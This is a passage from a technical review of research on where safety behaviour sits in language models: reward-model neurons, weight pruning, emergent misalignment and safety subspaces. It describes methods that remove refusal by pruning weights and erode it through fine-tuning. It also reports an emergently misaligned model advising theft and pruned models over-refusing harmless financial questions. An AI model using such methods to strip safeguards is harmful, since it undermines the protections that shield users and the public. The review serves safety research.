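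The training method also guarantees part of the conclusion. With (IA)³, two models trained from the same starting point can differ only in their multipliers, so training for any two goals will produce different settings of the same set of neurons. The method didn't guarantee that both goals would change the same neurons most, so that overlap is a real finding. But the claim that the goals need different settings of those neurons requires other evidence.

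### Reward models trained for one goal or both

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, looked for the same conflict inside reward models themselves. If $r(p, y)$ is the score a reward model gives to response $y$ after prompt $p$, training adjusts the model so that

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(p,\,y^+) - r(p,\,y^-))}}$$

is close to 1 whenever people preferred response $y^+$ to response $y^-$. Reward models don't write or refuse anything, so these experiments measure a preference for helpful or harmless responses.

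They used three sizes of GPT-2 and three of SmolLM2, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained each on Bai and colleagues' helpfulness data, on the harmlessness data and on both, using three random seeds for each combination, which produced 54 reward models. Unlike Chen and colleagues, they trained all the weights. This is closer to ordinary practice, but it makes patching less certain because a neuron's function may have changed between models.

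They ranked neurons by average activation instead of by how much training had changed them, and took the top tenth in each model. Of the neurons on either the helpfulness or the harmlessness list, about 50% were on both. The top neurons were concentrated in late layers, so the fairer baseline is random lists with the same number of neurons in each layer, which overlapped by 30%. Random lists spread evenly through a model would overlap by only about 5%.

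Even 30% may be too low a baseline. All the reward models of a given size start from the same pretrained network, and some of its neurons are probably active on almost any conversation. These neurons would appear on both lists even if they had nothing to do with either goal. Comparing the lists with one from a reward model trained for an unrelated goal would show how much of the overlap comes from such neurons, but Tanwar and Atanasova trained models only for helpfulness and harmlessness.

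### What removing the neurons shows

To see what the neurons do, Tanwar and Atanasova ablated them by setting their activations to zero. Ablating the top neurons in the harmlessness-trained models lowered accuracy on harmlessness tasks by an average of 12 percentage points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks. In the helpfulness-trained models, ablation lowered accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tasks by 5. They conclude that each goal's neurons support that goal and suppress the other.

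The results on individual tasks suggest a simpler explanation. This table shows the average accuracy before and after ablation on four tasks in which the reward model chooses between two responses, so guessing would score 50%.

| Task: prefer the... | Harmlessness-trained | Helpfulness-trained |
|---|---|---|
| refusal of a dangerous request | 95.8% → 71.9% | 0.2% → 14.1% |
| answer to an alarming but harmless question (XSTest) | 5.8% → 32.8% | 91.4% → 70.1% |
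| better answer to an easy instruction (AlpacaEval) | 17.8% → 35.4% | 87.4% → 69.0% |
| answer that follows the instruction over a misleading one (LLMBar) | 74.3% → 62.3% | 23.5% → 31.1% |

All eight scores moved towards 50%. A damaged reward model chooses more randomly, which lowers scores that were above 50% and raises scores that were below it. Each model was far below 50% on some tasks that favour the other goal, so general damage would raise those scores and make it look as if ablation had released a suppressed ability. Tanwar and Atanasova also found that ablation pushed the reward scores closer to zero, as would be expected from general damage.

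They then divided the neurons into three groups and ablated each group in the reward models trained on both goals. Before ablation, these mixed models averaged 61.0% on harmlessness tasks and 50.5% on helpfulness tasks.

| Neurons ablated | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| shared by both goals | −10.0 | −4.4 |
| harmlessness only | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| helpfulness only | 0.0 | −0.8 |

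The shared neurons clearly matter most to the mixed models' choices. But with an overlap of 50%, the shared group is about twice as large as either of the other groups, and neurons on both lists are probably among the most active, so zeroing them disturbs the models more. Many scores moved towards 50% here too. Accuracy at preferring appropriate refusals on XSTest fell from 87% to 62%, while accuracy on one set of misleading answers rose from 21% to 36%.

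Removing the harmlessness-only neurons has a small average effect because two opposite changes largely cancel. Without those neurons, the mixed models preferred the answer to harmless XSTest questions more often (69%, up from 62%) and the refusal of dangerous requests less often (38%, down from 44%). Both scores moved away from 50%, so general damage can't explain these changes. The neurons seem to increase the preference for refusal whether or not the request is harmful. Removing them lowered scores on helpfulness tasks by less than a point, so part of this preference can be separated from helpfulness by removing neurons.

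### Conflict over refusal, but not over ordinary tasks

Tanwar and Atanasova tested whether the two goals pull the shared neurons in different directions, which ablation can't show. They patched the shared neurons in the mixed models, first with activations from the helpfulness-trained model and then with activations from the harmlessness-trained one. They scored each task +1 if both patches moved accuracy in the same direction, −1 if in opposite directions, and 0 if neither changed it.

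The average was −0.50 on harmlessness tasks and −0.04 on helpfulness tasks. If all 48 harmlessness comparisons (six models on eight tasks) count equally and all showed some change, the patches had opposite effects in 36 and the same effect in 12. Under the same assumptions, the 17 helpfulness tasks would split into 53 opposite and 49 the same, about what chance would give. Patching random neurons as a control gave 0.38 on harmlessness tasks and 0.09 on helpfulness tasks.

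The shared neurons carry conflicting signals on harmlessness tasks, but there is almost no evidence that they do on helpfulness tasks. Tanwar and Atanasova describe these neurons as areas of representational conflict, which is too broad given the helpfulness result.

The eight harmlessness tasks also overlap in what they measure. Five reward a preference for refusal, two reward a preference for answering harmless requests, and one includes both. If one patch increased the preference for refusal and the other reduced it, accuracy would move in opposite directions on almost all of these tasks. The −0.50 may therefore come from this single difference between the patches. This fits Chen and colleagues' results, which also come from prompts where the main choice is whether to comply.

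### Why shared neurons need not mean shared features

Features seldom have neurons to themselves, so two features can use all the same neurons and still be separable, as in this hypothetical network. It has two neurons with activations $n_1$ and $n_2$, and a later layer computes

$$\text{helpfulness} = n_1 + n_2, \qquad \text{harmlessness} = n_1 - n_2.$$

Suppose helpfulness training sets the neurons to $(5, 3)$, which gives a helpfulness of 8 and a harmlessness of 2. Harmlessness training sets them to $(5, -3)$, which gives a helpfulness of 2 and a harmlessness of 8. Both goals use both neurons, so the overlap is 100%. Copying the activations from the helpful model into the harmless one adds 6 to helpfulness and subtracts 6 from harmlessness, and copying in the other direction does the opposite. From these results alone, an experimenter would conclude that the goals need incompatible settings.

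But setting the neurons to $(8, 0)$ gives 8 for both. The two features lie along perpendicular directions, $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, so either can change without affecting the other. Patching did not reveal this because it copied whole activations, which carry both features. Neither model had learned the better setting because neither had been trained for both goals.

Real neurons may be less flexible, so we need to look at models trained for both goals. Tanwar and Atanasova report that these mixed models often did worse than the single-goal ones. Of the items that at least one single-goal model got right, the mixed models got 57% on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. But this comparison is very demanding, because when one single-goal model nearly always prefers the refusal and the other nearly always prefers the answer, one of them will be right about almost every item, even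 if neither can tell a harmful request from a harmless one.

XSTest is a better test because it includes both harmful and harmless requests. The harmlessness-trained models correctly preferred the refusal on 99% of harmful requests but the answer on only 6% of harmless ones, an average of 52%. The helpfulness-trained models scored 12% and 91%, an average of 51%. The mixed models scored 86% and 64%, an average of 75%. They distinguished harmful from harmless requests much better than either single-goal model, which shows that one set of neurons can serve both goals at least partly.

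Combining the goals also reduced accuracy much less in the largest model. On held-out data similar to the training data, the mixed version of the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 was about one point less accurate than the average of its single-goal versions. For the five smaller models, the gap was 3.5 to 6 points. Bai and colleagues had seen the same trend in preference models of up to 52 billion parameters. Six models from two families are too few to establish how the gap changes with size, but these results fit a shortage of capacity better than a conflict that no setting could resolve.

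ArmoRM, a reward model based on Llama 3 8B, offers weak evidence that shared activations don't have to produce conflict. It gives each response 19 labelled scores, including one for helpfulness and one for safety, and then combines them. In an informal analysis of 1,600 responses, the helpfulness and safety scores tended to rise together, with a rank correlation of 0.71. The vectors that turn the model's activations into the 19 scores were nearly perpendicular, and their overlap explained only 28% of the variation in how strongly pairs of scores were correlated. The rest may come from the activations, if responses that are good in one way are often good in others. But the labels are not a reliable guide to what the scores measure, since on the same dataset the response people preferred got the higher helpfulness score only 43% of the time.

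### Whether any preference training would change the same neurons

Chen and colleagues' low correlations with reasoning and information extraction are good evidence that not every kind of preference training changes the same neurons. If every kind did, the overlap between helpfulness and harmlessness would mean less. The overlap also doesn't depend on comparing two halves of one dataset, because one of the helpfulness sets came from a separate collection of human preferences on subjects such as cooking and legal advice.

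Even so, the reasoning and extraction data differ from the safety and helpfulness data in the kind of text as well as the goal. Conversation and advice mostly use ordinary prose, while mathematics, programming and extraction use more technical text. Neurons that control tone or sentence structure could appear important for both helpfulness and harmlessness just because both involve ordinary prose. A useful control would be to train a chat model for an unrelated goal, such as shorter responses, and see whether the neurons important for that goal overlap just as much with those for helpfulness and harmlessness.

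Looking only at the top-ranked neurons can also miss small changes spread across a model. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues studied four models with up to eight billion parameters and found that neurons linked to toxic language accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. The rest came from shifts distributed across all the neurons. This doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues' patching results, because toxicity is only one part of harmlessness and Chen and colleagues chose their neurons by a different rule. But it shows that how much of a behaviour researchers can trace to a group of neurons depends on how they choose the group.

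Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used another detection method and found evidence of greater separability. In *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, they identified safety neurons that make up less than 1% of a model's parameters and tuned them without reducing general skill. Because this result concerns general skill, it does not rule out a conflict over whether to comply with harmful requests.

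Both comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness also leave out attention, which each layer divides among parallel components called heads. Cai, Wen and colleagues found in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* that the conflict between safety and utility varies substantially from head to head. Neuron overlap therefore doesn't measure how entangled the two goals are in the model as a whole.

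## Pruning the weights behind refusal and behind harmful answers

Unlike patching, pruning changes the trained network itself. Researchers set chosen weights to zero to test which ones a behaviour needs. They have pruned the weights behind refusal and, more recently, those behind harmful generation. In aligned models, both behaviours depend on a small fraction of the weights, and removing those weights does fairly little damage to general ability. However, pruning the weights behind harmful generation also makes the models less likely to help.

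### How to score a weight

The usual importance score comes from SNIP, a method for shrinking networks. It uses the model's loss on a response, $\mathcal{L} = -\log P(\text{response}\mid\text{prompt})$, which is low when the model gives that response a high probability. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as a weight $w$ changes. If the loss changed along a straight line, setting $w$ to zero would change it by

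$$\mathcal{L}(w=0)-\mathcal{L}(w)\;\approx\;-\,w\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial w}.$$

For a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2, the estimated rise in loss is 0.1, which makes the response about 10% less likely. One forward and backward pass scores every weight, which takes much less compute than removing billions of weights one at a time. But the loss doesn't change linearly as a weight is reduced to zero, so the estimate can be wrong for a single weight. It also ignores how weights interact when many are removed at once.

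A high score on refusals doesn't mean that a weight is specific to refusal. Refusals are written in English, so weights that help the model write grammatical English score highly too. Researchers therefore score each weight on examples of the target behaviour and again on ordinary instructions. They keep the weights that rank high for the target but not for ordinary instructions, which is a set difference:

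$$S = S_{\text{target}} \setminus S_{\text{utility}}.$$

If weights A and B rank highest for refusals, and A and C rank highest for ordinary instructions, the set difference contains only B.

### Breaking refusal in Llama 2

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) applied this method to refusal in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2. They counted a response as a refusal if it contained stock refusal phrases. They measured utility as average accuracy on six benchmarks of reading, common sense and science.

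Zeroing the top-scoring refusal weights without subtracting the utility weights stopped the 7B model from refusing, but its accuracy fell from 58% to about 35%. Three of the benchmarks offer two options per question and three offer four, so guessing would score about 37.5%. The model had lost all the skill these benchmarks measure. Its failure to refuse is therefore weak evidence about refusal, because a model that can't write proper sentences can't decline a request in words.

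Removing less than 3% of the weights, chosen by set difference, made the 7B model comply with up to 92% of harmful requests while accuracy stayed above 50%. The drop in accuracy from 58% to 51% is a loss of about a third of the model's margin over guessing, though Wei and colleagues describe the effect on utility as mild.

They got a cleaner separation by splitting each weight matrix into components and removing some of those, instead of removing single weights. The components they removed mattered for refusals and were perpendicular to the ones that mattered for ordinary instructions. The 7B model then complied with 71% of harmful requests, and its accuracy on the six benchmarks was still 58%. By the removal test, much of refusal in this model is separable from the skills those benchmarks measure.

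The weights that ranked high for refusal and those that ranked high for utility overlapped less in the MLPs (multilayer perceptrons, the part of each layer that contains the neurons) than in the attention components. Refusal and general skill therefore seem to be more mixed in attention.

Probes didn't help to find the refusal weights. Probes on about half of the 1,024 attention heads in the 7B model distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy, and even the worst reached 78%. But pruning the heads with the best probe scores weakened refusal less than pruning the weights chosen by set difference, for the same loss in the model's accuracy. Harmfulness can be read from almost any head, so a good probe score doesn't identify the heads that refusal depends on.

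### Freezing the refusal weights

Fine-tuning a chat model can weaken refusal even when the training data is harmless. Wei and colleagues tested whether freezing the weights most important for refusal would prevent this. After fine-tuning on their largest dataset, the model complied with 94% of harmful requests when no weights were frozen and 89% when 67% of the weights were frozen. Freezing substantially reduced compliance only with the smallest dataset, from 53% to 23%.

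Their explanation is that fine-tuning creates new routes around the frozen weights. But fine-tuning may not need a new route, because a weight can be necessary for refusal without being enough to preserve it. Suppose a frozen weight multiplies an incoming signal by 1, and the model refuses if the result is above 0.5. If fine-tuning changes earlier weights so that the signal drops from 1 to 0.2, the model stops refusing even though the frozen weight hasn't changed.

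Other researchers have had more success with freezing. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) cite two studies in which freezing safety neurons or layers preserved safety during fine-tuning. They then ask whether these methods find a stable set of weights.

### Whether different examples lead to the same weights

Li and colleagues ran the SNIP method on four chat models with ten different sets of harmful requests, which gave ten lists of safety weights per model. They divided the number of weights on all ten lists by the number on at least one. This ratio was between 0.28 and 0.46, and fell to between 0.15 and 0.26 after they subtracted the utility weights. They conclude that current methods don't find a stable safety region.

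A ten-way overlap is a very strict measure, though. If 80% of each list were common to all ten and the other 20% were unique to that list, the overlap would be

$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 10\times 0.2}\approx 0.29,$$

while random lists would have an overlap of practically zero. The true common core is probably smaller than 80%, since the remaining weights are likely to overlap too. But the low figures are compatible with a sizeable core surrounded by weights that depend on the examples.

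The drop in overlap after subtracting the utility weights is more of a problem. In one comparison on Llama 2 7B, the overlap fell from 0.29 to 0.18, which is only possible if at least about 45% of the weights on all ten lists also ranked high for ordinary instructions. Much of what looked like a stable safety region was therefore useful for language in general. The remaining weights also varied with the type of harm. When each list came from a single type, such as drugs or cybercrime, lists for types with similar content tended to overlap more.

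### Pruning harmful generation

Orgad and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind the Llama 2 study, scored weights on harmful answers instead of refusals.

They also kept the sign of each score. Wei and colleagues had used absolute values, which don't distinguish weights that help produce a response from weights that hinder it. Keeping the sign lets researchers prune only the weights whose removal should make harmful answers less likely.

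Orgad and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. They pruned 0.0005–0.001% of the parameters, at most about 80,000 of Llama's eight billion. They scored harmful generation from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, a classifier that gives low scores to answers that comply but contain nothing specific. The hardest test combined a forced opening with the removal of refusal, so that a low score would reflect lost ability and not just unwillingness.

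In that test, pruning cut the score on held-out requests from the dataset used to find the weights by 82% in Llama and by 95% and 91% in the two Qwen models. It lowered scores on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, by no more than five points. The effect was weaker on requests from a different dataset, where the pruned Llama scored 0.35, down from 0.67 before pruning, and the pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46. So pruning severely damaged the ability to generate harmful answers in some cases, but the largest model kept much of that ability.

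When the pruned models could refuse, they often went back to refusing even after a forced opening. When they couldn't, they often produced loops or strings of repeated letters.

Pruning also reduced harmful answers under other attacks. A role-play jailbreak in ten languages had almost no success against the pruned models. A very long prompt full of invented examples of compliance worked better, and pruning only lowered Llama's score under that attack from 0.43 to 0.24. But these attacks leave the refusal weights in place, so we can't tell from these results how much of the reduction comes from lost ability and how much from extra refusal.

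The weights behind harmful answers weren't specific to one kind of harm. The researchers identified weights using examples of only one kind, after removing any examples that also belonged to the kind they were going to test. Pruning the weights found from malware requests substantially reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. Different kinds of harmful generation therefore share some of the same weights, and some of the probing studies found a shared component in harm recognition too.

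### What the controls rule out

As a control, Orgad and colleagues also pruned random weights, matching the number and approximate size of the targeted weights in each component of the network. This changed neither harmful generation nor utility. The result shows that the choice of weights matters, but the control is easy to pass because removing so few random weights from a large model has little effect.

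Pruning the next-ranked weights also reduced harmful answers, but less than pruning the top-ranked ones, especially in the Qwen models and under stronger attacks. The importance score therefore ranks weights in a meaningful order, but there is no sharp line between the weights behind harmful answers and the rest.

In the most informative control, the researchers used the same procedure to target factual knowledge. They identified the weights that mattered for answering trivia questions, excluded those that also mattered for ordinary instructions, and pruned the remainder. In all three models, factual accuracy and harmful generation then fell roughly in proportion. Excluding the weights that matter for ordinary instructions therefore doesn't make every ability separable.

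But factual knowledge is a broad ability, and harmful answers need facts, so some shared damage is unsurprising. A closer comparison would be a narrow, harmless kind of writing, such as recipes or cover letters. If researchers could prune the ability to write recipes just as cleanly, separability would be a feature of specialised writing in general rather than of harm in particular. Orgad and colleagues accept that other abilities may be separable too.

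### Whether the set difference builds in the result

Pruning only the set difference leaves in place the weights that matter most for ordinary instructions, so it isn't surprising that the model keeps its ordinary skills. But this method doesn't guarantee fewer harmful answers. Suppose harmful answers depend on 100 weights, and 90 of those also rank high for utility. The method then prunes only the other ten. If harmful answers depend mostly on the 90, pruning the ten will barely reduce them. Pruning some of the 90 would reduce harmful answers, but it would also damage utility.

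Orgad and colleagues plotted harm prevented against utility lost, with utility measured by TriviaQA accuracy. The curves differ between models, which suggests that the set difference doesn't create separability by itself. With a forced opening and a loss of at most five points of accuracy, pruning reduced harmful generation by 92% in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, but by only 48% in the pretrained version and 18% in the pretrained Mistral 7B. Separability also increased with size among Qwen2.5 chat models. Harmful generation was inseparable from utility at 1.5 billion parameters, separable with a significant loss of utility at 7 billion, and most separable at 14 and 32 billion.

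The curves answer the worry about circularity well, but they count only a drop in TriviaQA performance as damage, so a model could become much less willing to help without coming any closer to the damage limit. They also cover only part of the mechanism. Orgad and colleagues say that the pruned weights are necessary for harmful generation but not sufficient, because a model that keeps only those weights doesn't work at all. Harmful answers also depend on the general language weights that the set difference excludes from pruning.

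The lists of weights for harmful answers and for trivia barely overlapped, but the researchers had already subtracted the weights for ordinary instructions from both, which would have removed many of the weights the two lists shared. The overlap between different kinds of harm is better evidence, since it was substantial even after the same subtraction.

### Separability grows with preference training

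OLMo 3 7B has public checkpoints from each stage of its training, so Orgad and colleagues could see when harmful generation became separable. The table shows the largest reduction in harmful generation they achieved while losing at most five points on TriviaQA. They removed refusal from only the last three checkpoints.

| After this stage of training | Forced opening | Forced opening, refusal removed |
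|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 37.1% | |
| Mid-training | 46.4% | |
| Long-context training | 70.4% | |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 98.0% | 83.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 72.8% |

After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example responses, pruning reduced harmful answers mainly by making the model refuse more. Most of the effect vanished once the model no longer refused. From preference training onwards, pruning also damaged the model's ability to give harmful answers. The lower figure after reinforcement learning probably means little, because the last two stages were almost equal with a budget of ten points, at 94.1% and 95.6%.

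Orgad and colleagues conclude that alignment training concentrates harmful generation in fewer weights, an effect they call mechanistic compression. Mistral-7B-Instruct fits this account. It had instruction tuning but no explicit safety training, and with refusal removed, pruning reduced its harmful generation by only 12%. The pretrained Qwen models were already highly separable, but they also refused some requests, so their pretraining data may have included examples of refusal.

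These results don't isolate the cause. Preference training came late in OLMo's development, so the amount of training could matter as well as the kind, and the researchers say a controlled experiment is still needed. Even so, the results suggest that separability isn't a fixed property of language models and that developers may be increasing it without meaning to.

### Refusal, harm recognition and harmful generation

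Orgad and colleagues compared the effects of pruning the weights behind harmful generation with those of pruning the weights behind refusal. They also asked the models whether requests were harmful and why.

| Model | Weights pruned | Harmful generation (0–1) | Harmful requests refused | Harmful requests called harmful | Harmless requests called harmful | Quality of explanations (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
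| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 0.55 | 85% | 99% | 2% | 4.6 |
| | harmful generation | 0.04 | 99% | 100% | 32% | 4.2 |
| | refusal | 0.73 | 6% | 99% | 39% | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | none | 0.17 | 100% | 99% | 0% | 5.0 |
| | harmful generation | 0.00 | 100% | 90% | 8% | 3.9 |
| | refusal | 0.78 | 4% | 63% | 0% | 3.7 |

The columns for harmful generation and refusal show the double dissociation, since either function can go while the other stays.

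Pruning impaired harm recognition more than the researchers' summary suggests. Llama classified 32% of harmless requests as harmful after its harmful-generation weights were pruned, and Qwen failed to identify more than a third of harmful requests after its refusal weights were pruned. When a more aggressive method was used to remove refusal, Qwen produced fluent but mistaken explanations, such as that a request about pirating software was harmful because the phrase "pirate software" was ambiguous.

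Probes can distinguish harm recognition from refusal in many models, but these results show that pruning the weights behind one can still damage the other. The pruning studies test a model's answers rather than its activations, which may still contain a normal harm signal even when the model wrongly answers whether a request is harmful.

The researchers also tried to prune harm recognition itself. In Qwen, they could remove it while leaving most other abilities intact. In Llama, they found no way to remove it without the model also losing factual accuracy and coherence, so harm recognition in that model seems entangled with general language skill.

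### The cost to helpfulness

When Orgad and colleagues pruned the weights behind harmful generation, the models' general skill fell only a little. Average accuracy on the same kinds of benchmark that the Llama 2 study used fell from 63% to 58% in Llama and from 66% to 62% in Qwen2.5-14B. The models lost 14–20% of their margin over random guessing, which is less than Llama 2 lost in most of the single-weight pruning.

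Willingness to help declined more, and over-refusal explains at least part of the largest benchmark drop, which was in instruction following. The researchers tested over-refusal further with harmless questions about financial advice, a subject close to requests that models learn to refuse, such as those about insider trading. Pruning raised Llama's refusal rate on these questions from 2% to 70%. Qwen2.5-14B still fully answered 93% of them but began 73% of its responses with an apology.

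This is strong evidence that harmful generation and helpfulness are entangled in Llama, at least on sensitive subjects. Some of the pruned weights must normally suppress refusal. The benchmark averages can't show this because few of their questions are even close to subjects the model would refuse.

### What fine-tuning brings back

After Orgad and colleagues pruned the models, fine-tuning on a few harmful examples largely restored the models' ability to produce harmful answers, so the knowledge behind those answers must have survived.

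However, StrongREJECT scores exaggerate the recovery. In one test, the researchers asked for a poem praising genocide in the Second World War. The unpruned model wrote one, while the pruned model condemned the murder of six million Jews. StrongREJECT gave the condemnation a harm score of 0.47 and the praise 0.36. The researchers therefore had another model judge how useful each answer would be to someone with harmful intentions. Answers from the unpruned models had a median score of 9 out of 10, while those from the pruned models more often scored 4 or below.

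### Where the two functions are located

Refusal is concentrated in a small part of the network. Orgad and colleagues reproduced the effect of pruning all the refusal weights by pruning only those in five to seven consecutive layers, or 11–16% of each model. The weights behind harmful generation are few, but they are spread more widely. Reproducing the effect of pruning all of them took half of the layers in Llama, and in the Qwen models, no block of half the layers was enough.

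Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, reach a different conclusion, that harmful generation arises mainly in the MLPs of late layers. They studied Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models with one to seven billion parameters, using causal mediation analysis. They ran each model on a harmful prompt and a closely matched harmless one, such as tutorials for making a bomb and a book. They then patched activations from the harmless run into the harmful one, one component at a time. If $P_{\text{harm}}$ and $P_{\text{safe}}$ are the probabilities of each possible next token in the two original runs, and $P^{*}$ is the result after the patch, the component's indirect effect is

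$$\text{IE} = \lVert P_{\text{harm}} - P_{\text{safe}}\rVert_1 - \lVert P^{*} - P_{\text{safe}}\rVert_1.$$

A positive value means the patch moved the output towards that of the harmless run. Late MLPs had positive effects, up to about 0.15 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and most attention components had effects near zero.

This may not measure harmful generation. The two prompts differ in subject as well as in harmfulness, so a component that carries the subject would also have a positive effect. In the bomb and book example, replacing activations in some late layers changed the most likely next token from "calor" to "shelter", and neither looks like the start of a refusal or a harmful tutorial. Pairs of harmless prompts on different subjects would have been a useful control.

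The results for whole layers are also puzzling. Ganguli and Moraffah say they replaced all the activations at a layer with those from the harmless run. Everything after that layer should depend only on the harmless run, so the output should match that run whichever layer they chose. Yet they report almost no effect in the middle layers and a negative effect in the last one.

They also suggest that a sparse set of neurons in the last layer acts as a gate. Their evidence is that small blocks of neurons had tiny effects on their own, but we would expect the same result if the function were spread over many neurons. The pruning results are better evidence about location because they measure complete harmful answers.

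### Emergent misalignment depends on other weights

A model can also cause harm when nobody has asked for anything harmful. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on bad examples from one narrow subject makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5-14B suggested that a user who'd had enough of their husband steal from him to gain leverage.

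Orgad and colleagues identified weights that supported the responses of such misaligned models and pruned them from the original models before the fine-tuning. The pruned models learned the narrow bad behaviour as well as the unpruned ones did, but gave far fewer misaligned answers on other subjects. Pruning weights found with one subject (medical advice, extreme sports or risky finance) often prevented misalignment from fine-tuning on another. The loss of utility was usually small, although Qwen2.5-14B lost significant coding ability in one case.

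Pruning the weights behind harmful generation only occasionally reduced emergent misalignment, and by much less. So answering harmful requests and giving harmful answers to innocent questions seem to depend on largely different weights, which means harmlessness has at least one more separable part.

But emergent misalignment may be fragile. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that it appeared consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and that stopping the fine-tuning early usually avoided it while keeping over 90% of the performance on the training task. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Slightly different training may therefore have prevented the misalignment without pruning.

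Evidence from activations also suggests that broad misalignment can be blocked separately. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), removing a small subspace from a model's activations throughout fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment, while removing a random subspace of the same size left 27.5% of answers misaligned. But removing the first subspace from the weight gradients instead made no difference, so a subspace that controls a behaviour in the activations may not control it in the weight updates.

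## Whether fine-tuning updates contain a safety subspace

Fine-tuning usually changes almost all of a model's weights a little, so some researchers have looked for safety in the main directions of that change instead of pruning individual weights. They hoped to find a safety subspace, a small set of directions that holds what safety training taught the model and little else. Developers could then protect that subspace while customers fine-tune the model. The largest directions of change don't seem to be specific to safety, though subspaces chosen in other ways have had some success.

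### From a weight update to a subspace

Companies often publish a model both before and after alignment training. Subtracting the base weights from the aligned weights, one matrix at a time, gives the alignment update $\Delta$. Singular value decomposition writes it as a sum of simple pieces, from strongest to weakest:

$$\Delta = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i s_i\,u_i v_i^\top.$$

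Each piece multiplies the incoming activation's component along $v_i$ by $s_i$ and adds the result to the output along $u_i$. The first $k$ output directions span the candidate safety subspace. If $U_k$ is the matrix with those directions as its columns, the projection $P_k = U_k U_k^\top$ splits any later update $D$ into a part inside the subspace, $P_k D$, and a part outside it, $D - P_k D$.

*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) builds a defence on this idea. LoRA fine-tunes a model using less memory by freezing the original weights and learning an update with few nonzero singular values. Safe LoRA compares each layer's LoRA update with its projection onto the alignment update, and replaces the update with the projection where the two are too dissimilar. The default projection uses all the alignment directions but weights each by $s_i^2$, so those with the largest singular values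 dominate.

Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 7B to summarise conversations, with some harmful examples mixed in. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of its answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5. Fine-tuning raised the average from 1.06 to 2.63, and projecting about 11% of the layers brought it back down to 1.30. Fine-tuning also raised the overlap between the model's summaries and reference summaries from 34% to 50.7%, and the overlap was still 49.8% after the projection.

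After fine-tuning on harmful examples alone, applying Safe LoRA's projection to every layer returned both harmfulness and general response quality to about their original levels. Erasing most of the update would have done the same, so the summarisation result is better evidence for a safety subspace. But the layers that Safe LoRA did not project could have carried the summarisation skill.

### Keeping only the part inside the subspace

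Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested the assumption behind such defences on Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, 3B and 7B. They took candidate subspaces from the companies' alignment updates and from updates they made by training base models on safe answers.

In the first experiment, they fine-tuned each aligned model on mathematics problems and, separately, on harmful answers. They then kept only the part of each update inside the subspace. To measure how much of the update this was, they used the energy-kept ratio,

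$$\mathcal{E}_k(D) = \frac{\lVert P_k D\rVert_F^2}{\lVert D\rVert_F^2},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. There were two controls. One used $k$ of the alignment update's own singular directions, picked at random, and the other took its directions from a random matrix.

Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful updates had no more of their energy in the leading directions than mathematics updates did, as they should have if those directions held safety. For both kinds of update, the share of energy in the subspace rose in proportion to the subspace's size, and the controls gave the same result. But equal amounts of the update had different effects on behaviour. The table shows the results of keeping a quarter of the directions. Utility is accuracy on GSM8K after mathematics training. Harmfulness is GPT-4o-mini's rating, from 1 to 5, of answers to a set of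 harmful requests after harmful training.

| Model and score | Before | Full update | Leading directions | Alignment directions picked at random | Random matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, utility | 13% | 36% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, harmfulness | 2.80 | 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.11 | 3.05 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, utility | 47% | 61% | 53% | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, harmfulness | 1.55 | 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.66 | 1.65 |
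| Qwen2.5 3B, utility | 61% | 72% | 64% | 63% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, harmfulness | 1.47 | 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.55 | 1.50 |
| Llama 2 7B, utility | 20% | 30% | 24% | 23% | 23% |
| Llama 2 7B, harmfulness | 1.74 | 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, utility | 74% | 81% | 74% | 75% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, harmfulness | 1.30 | 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.44 | 1.40 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the leading directions amplify whatever the model is being trained to do, useful or harmful. On this view, they show where the model is most sensitive to change, not where it stores safety. The results for the two smallest models fit this view well. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the leading directions produced 43% of the gain in mathematics and 46% of the rise in harmfulness, while the controls produced about 20% of each.

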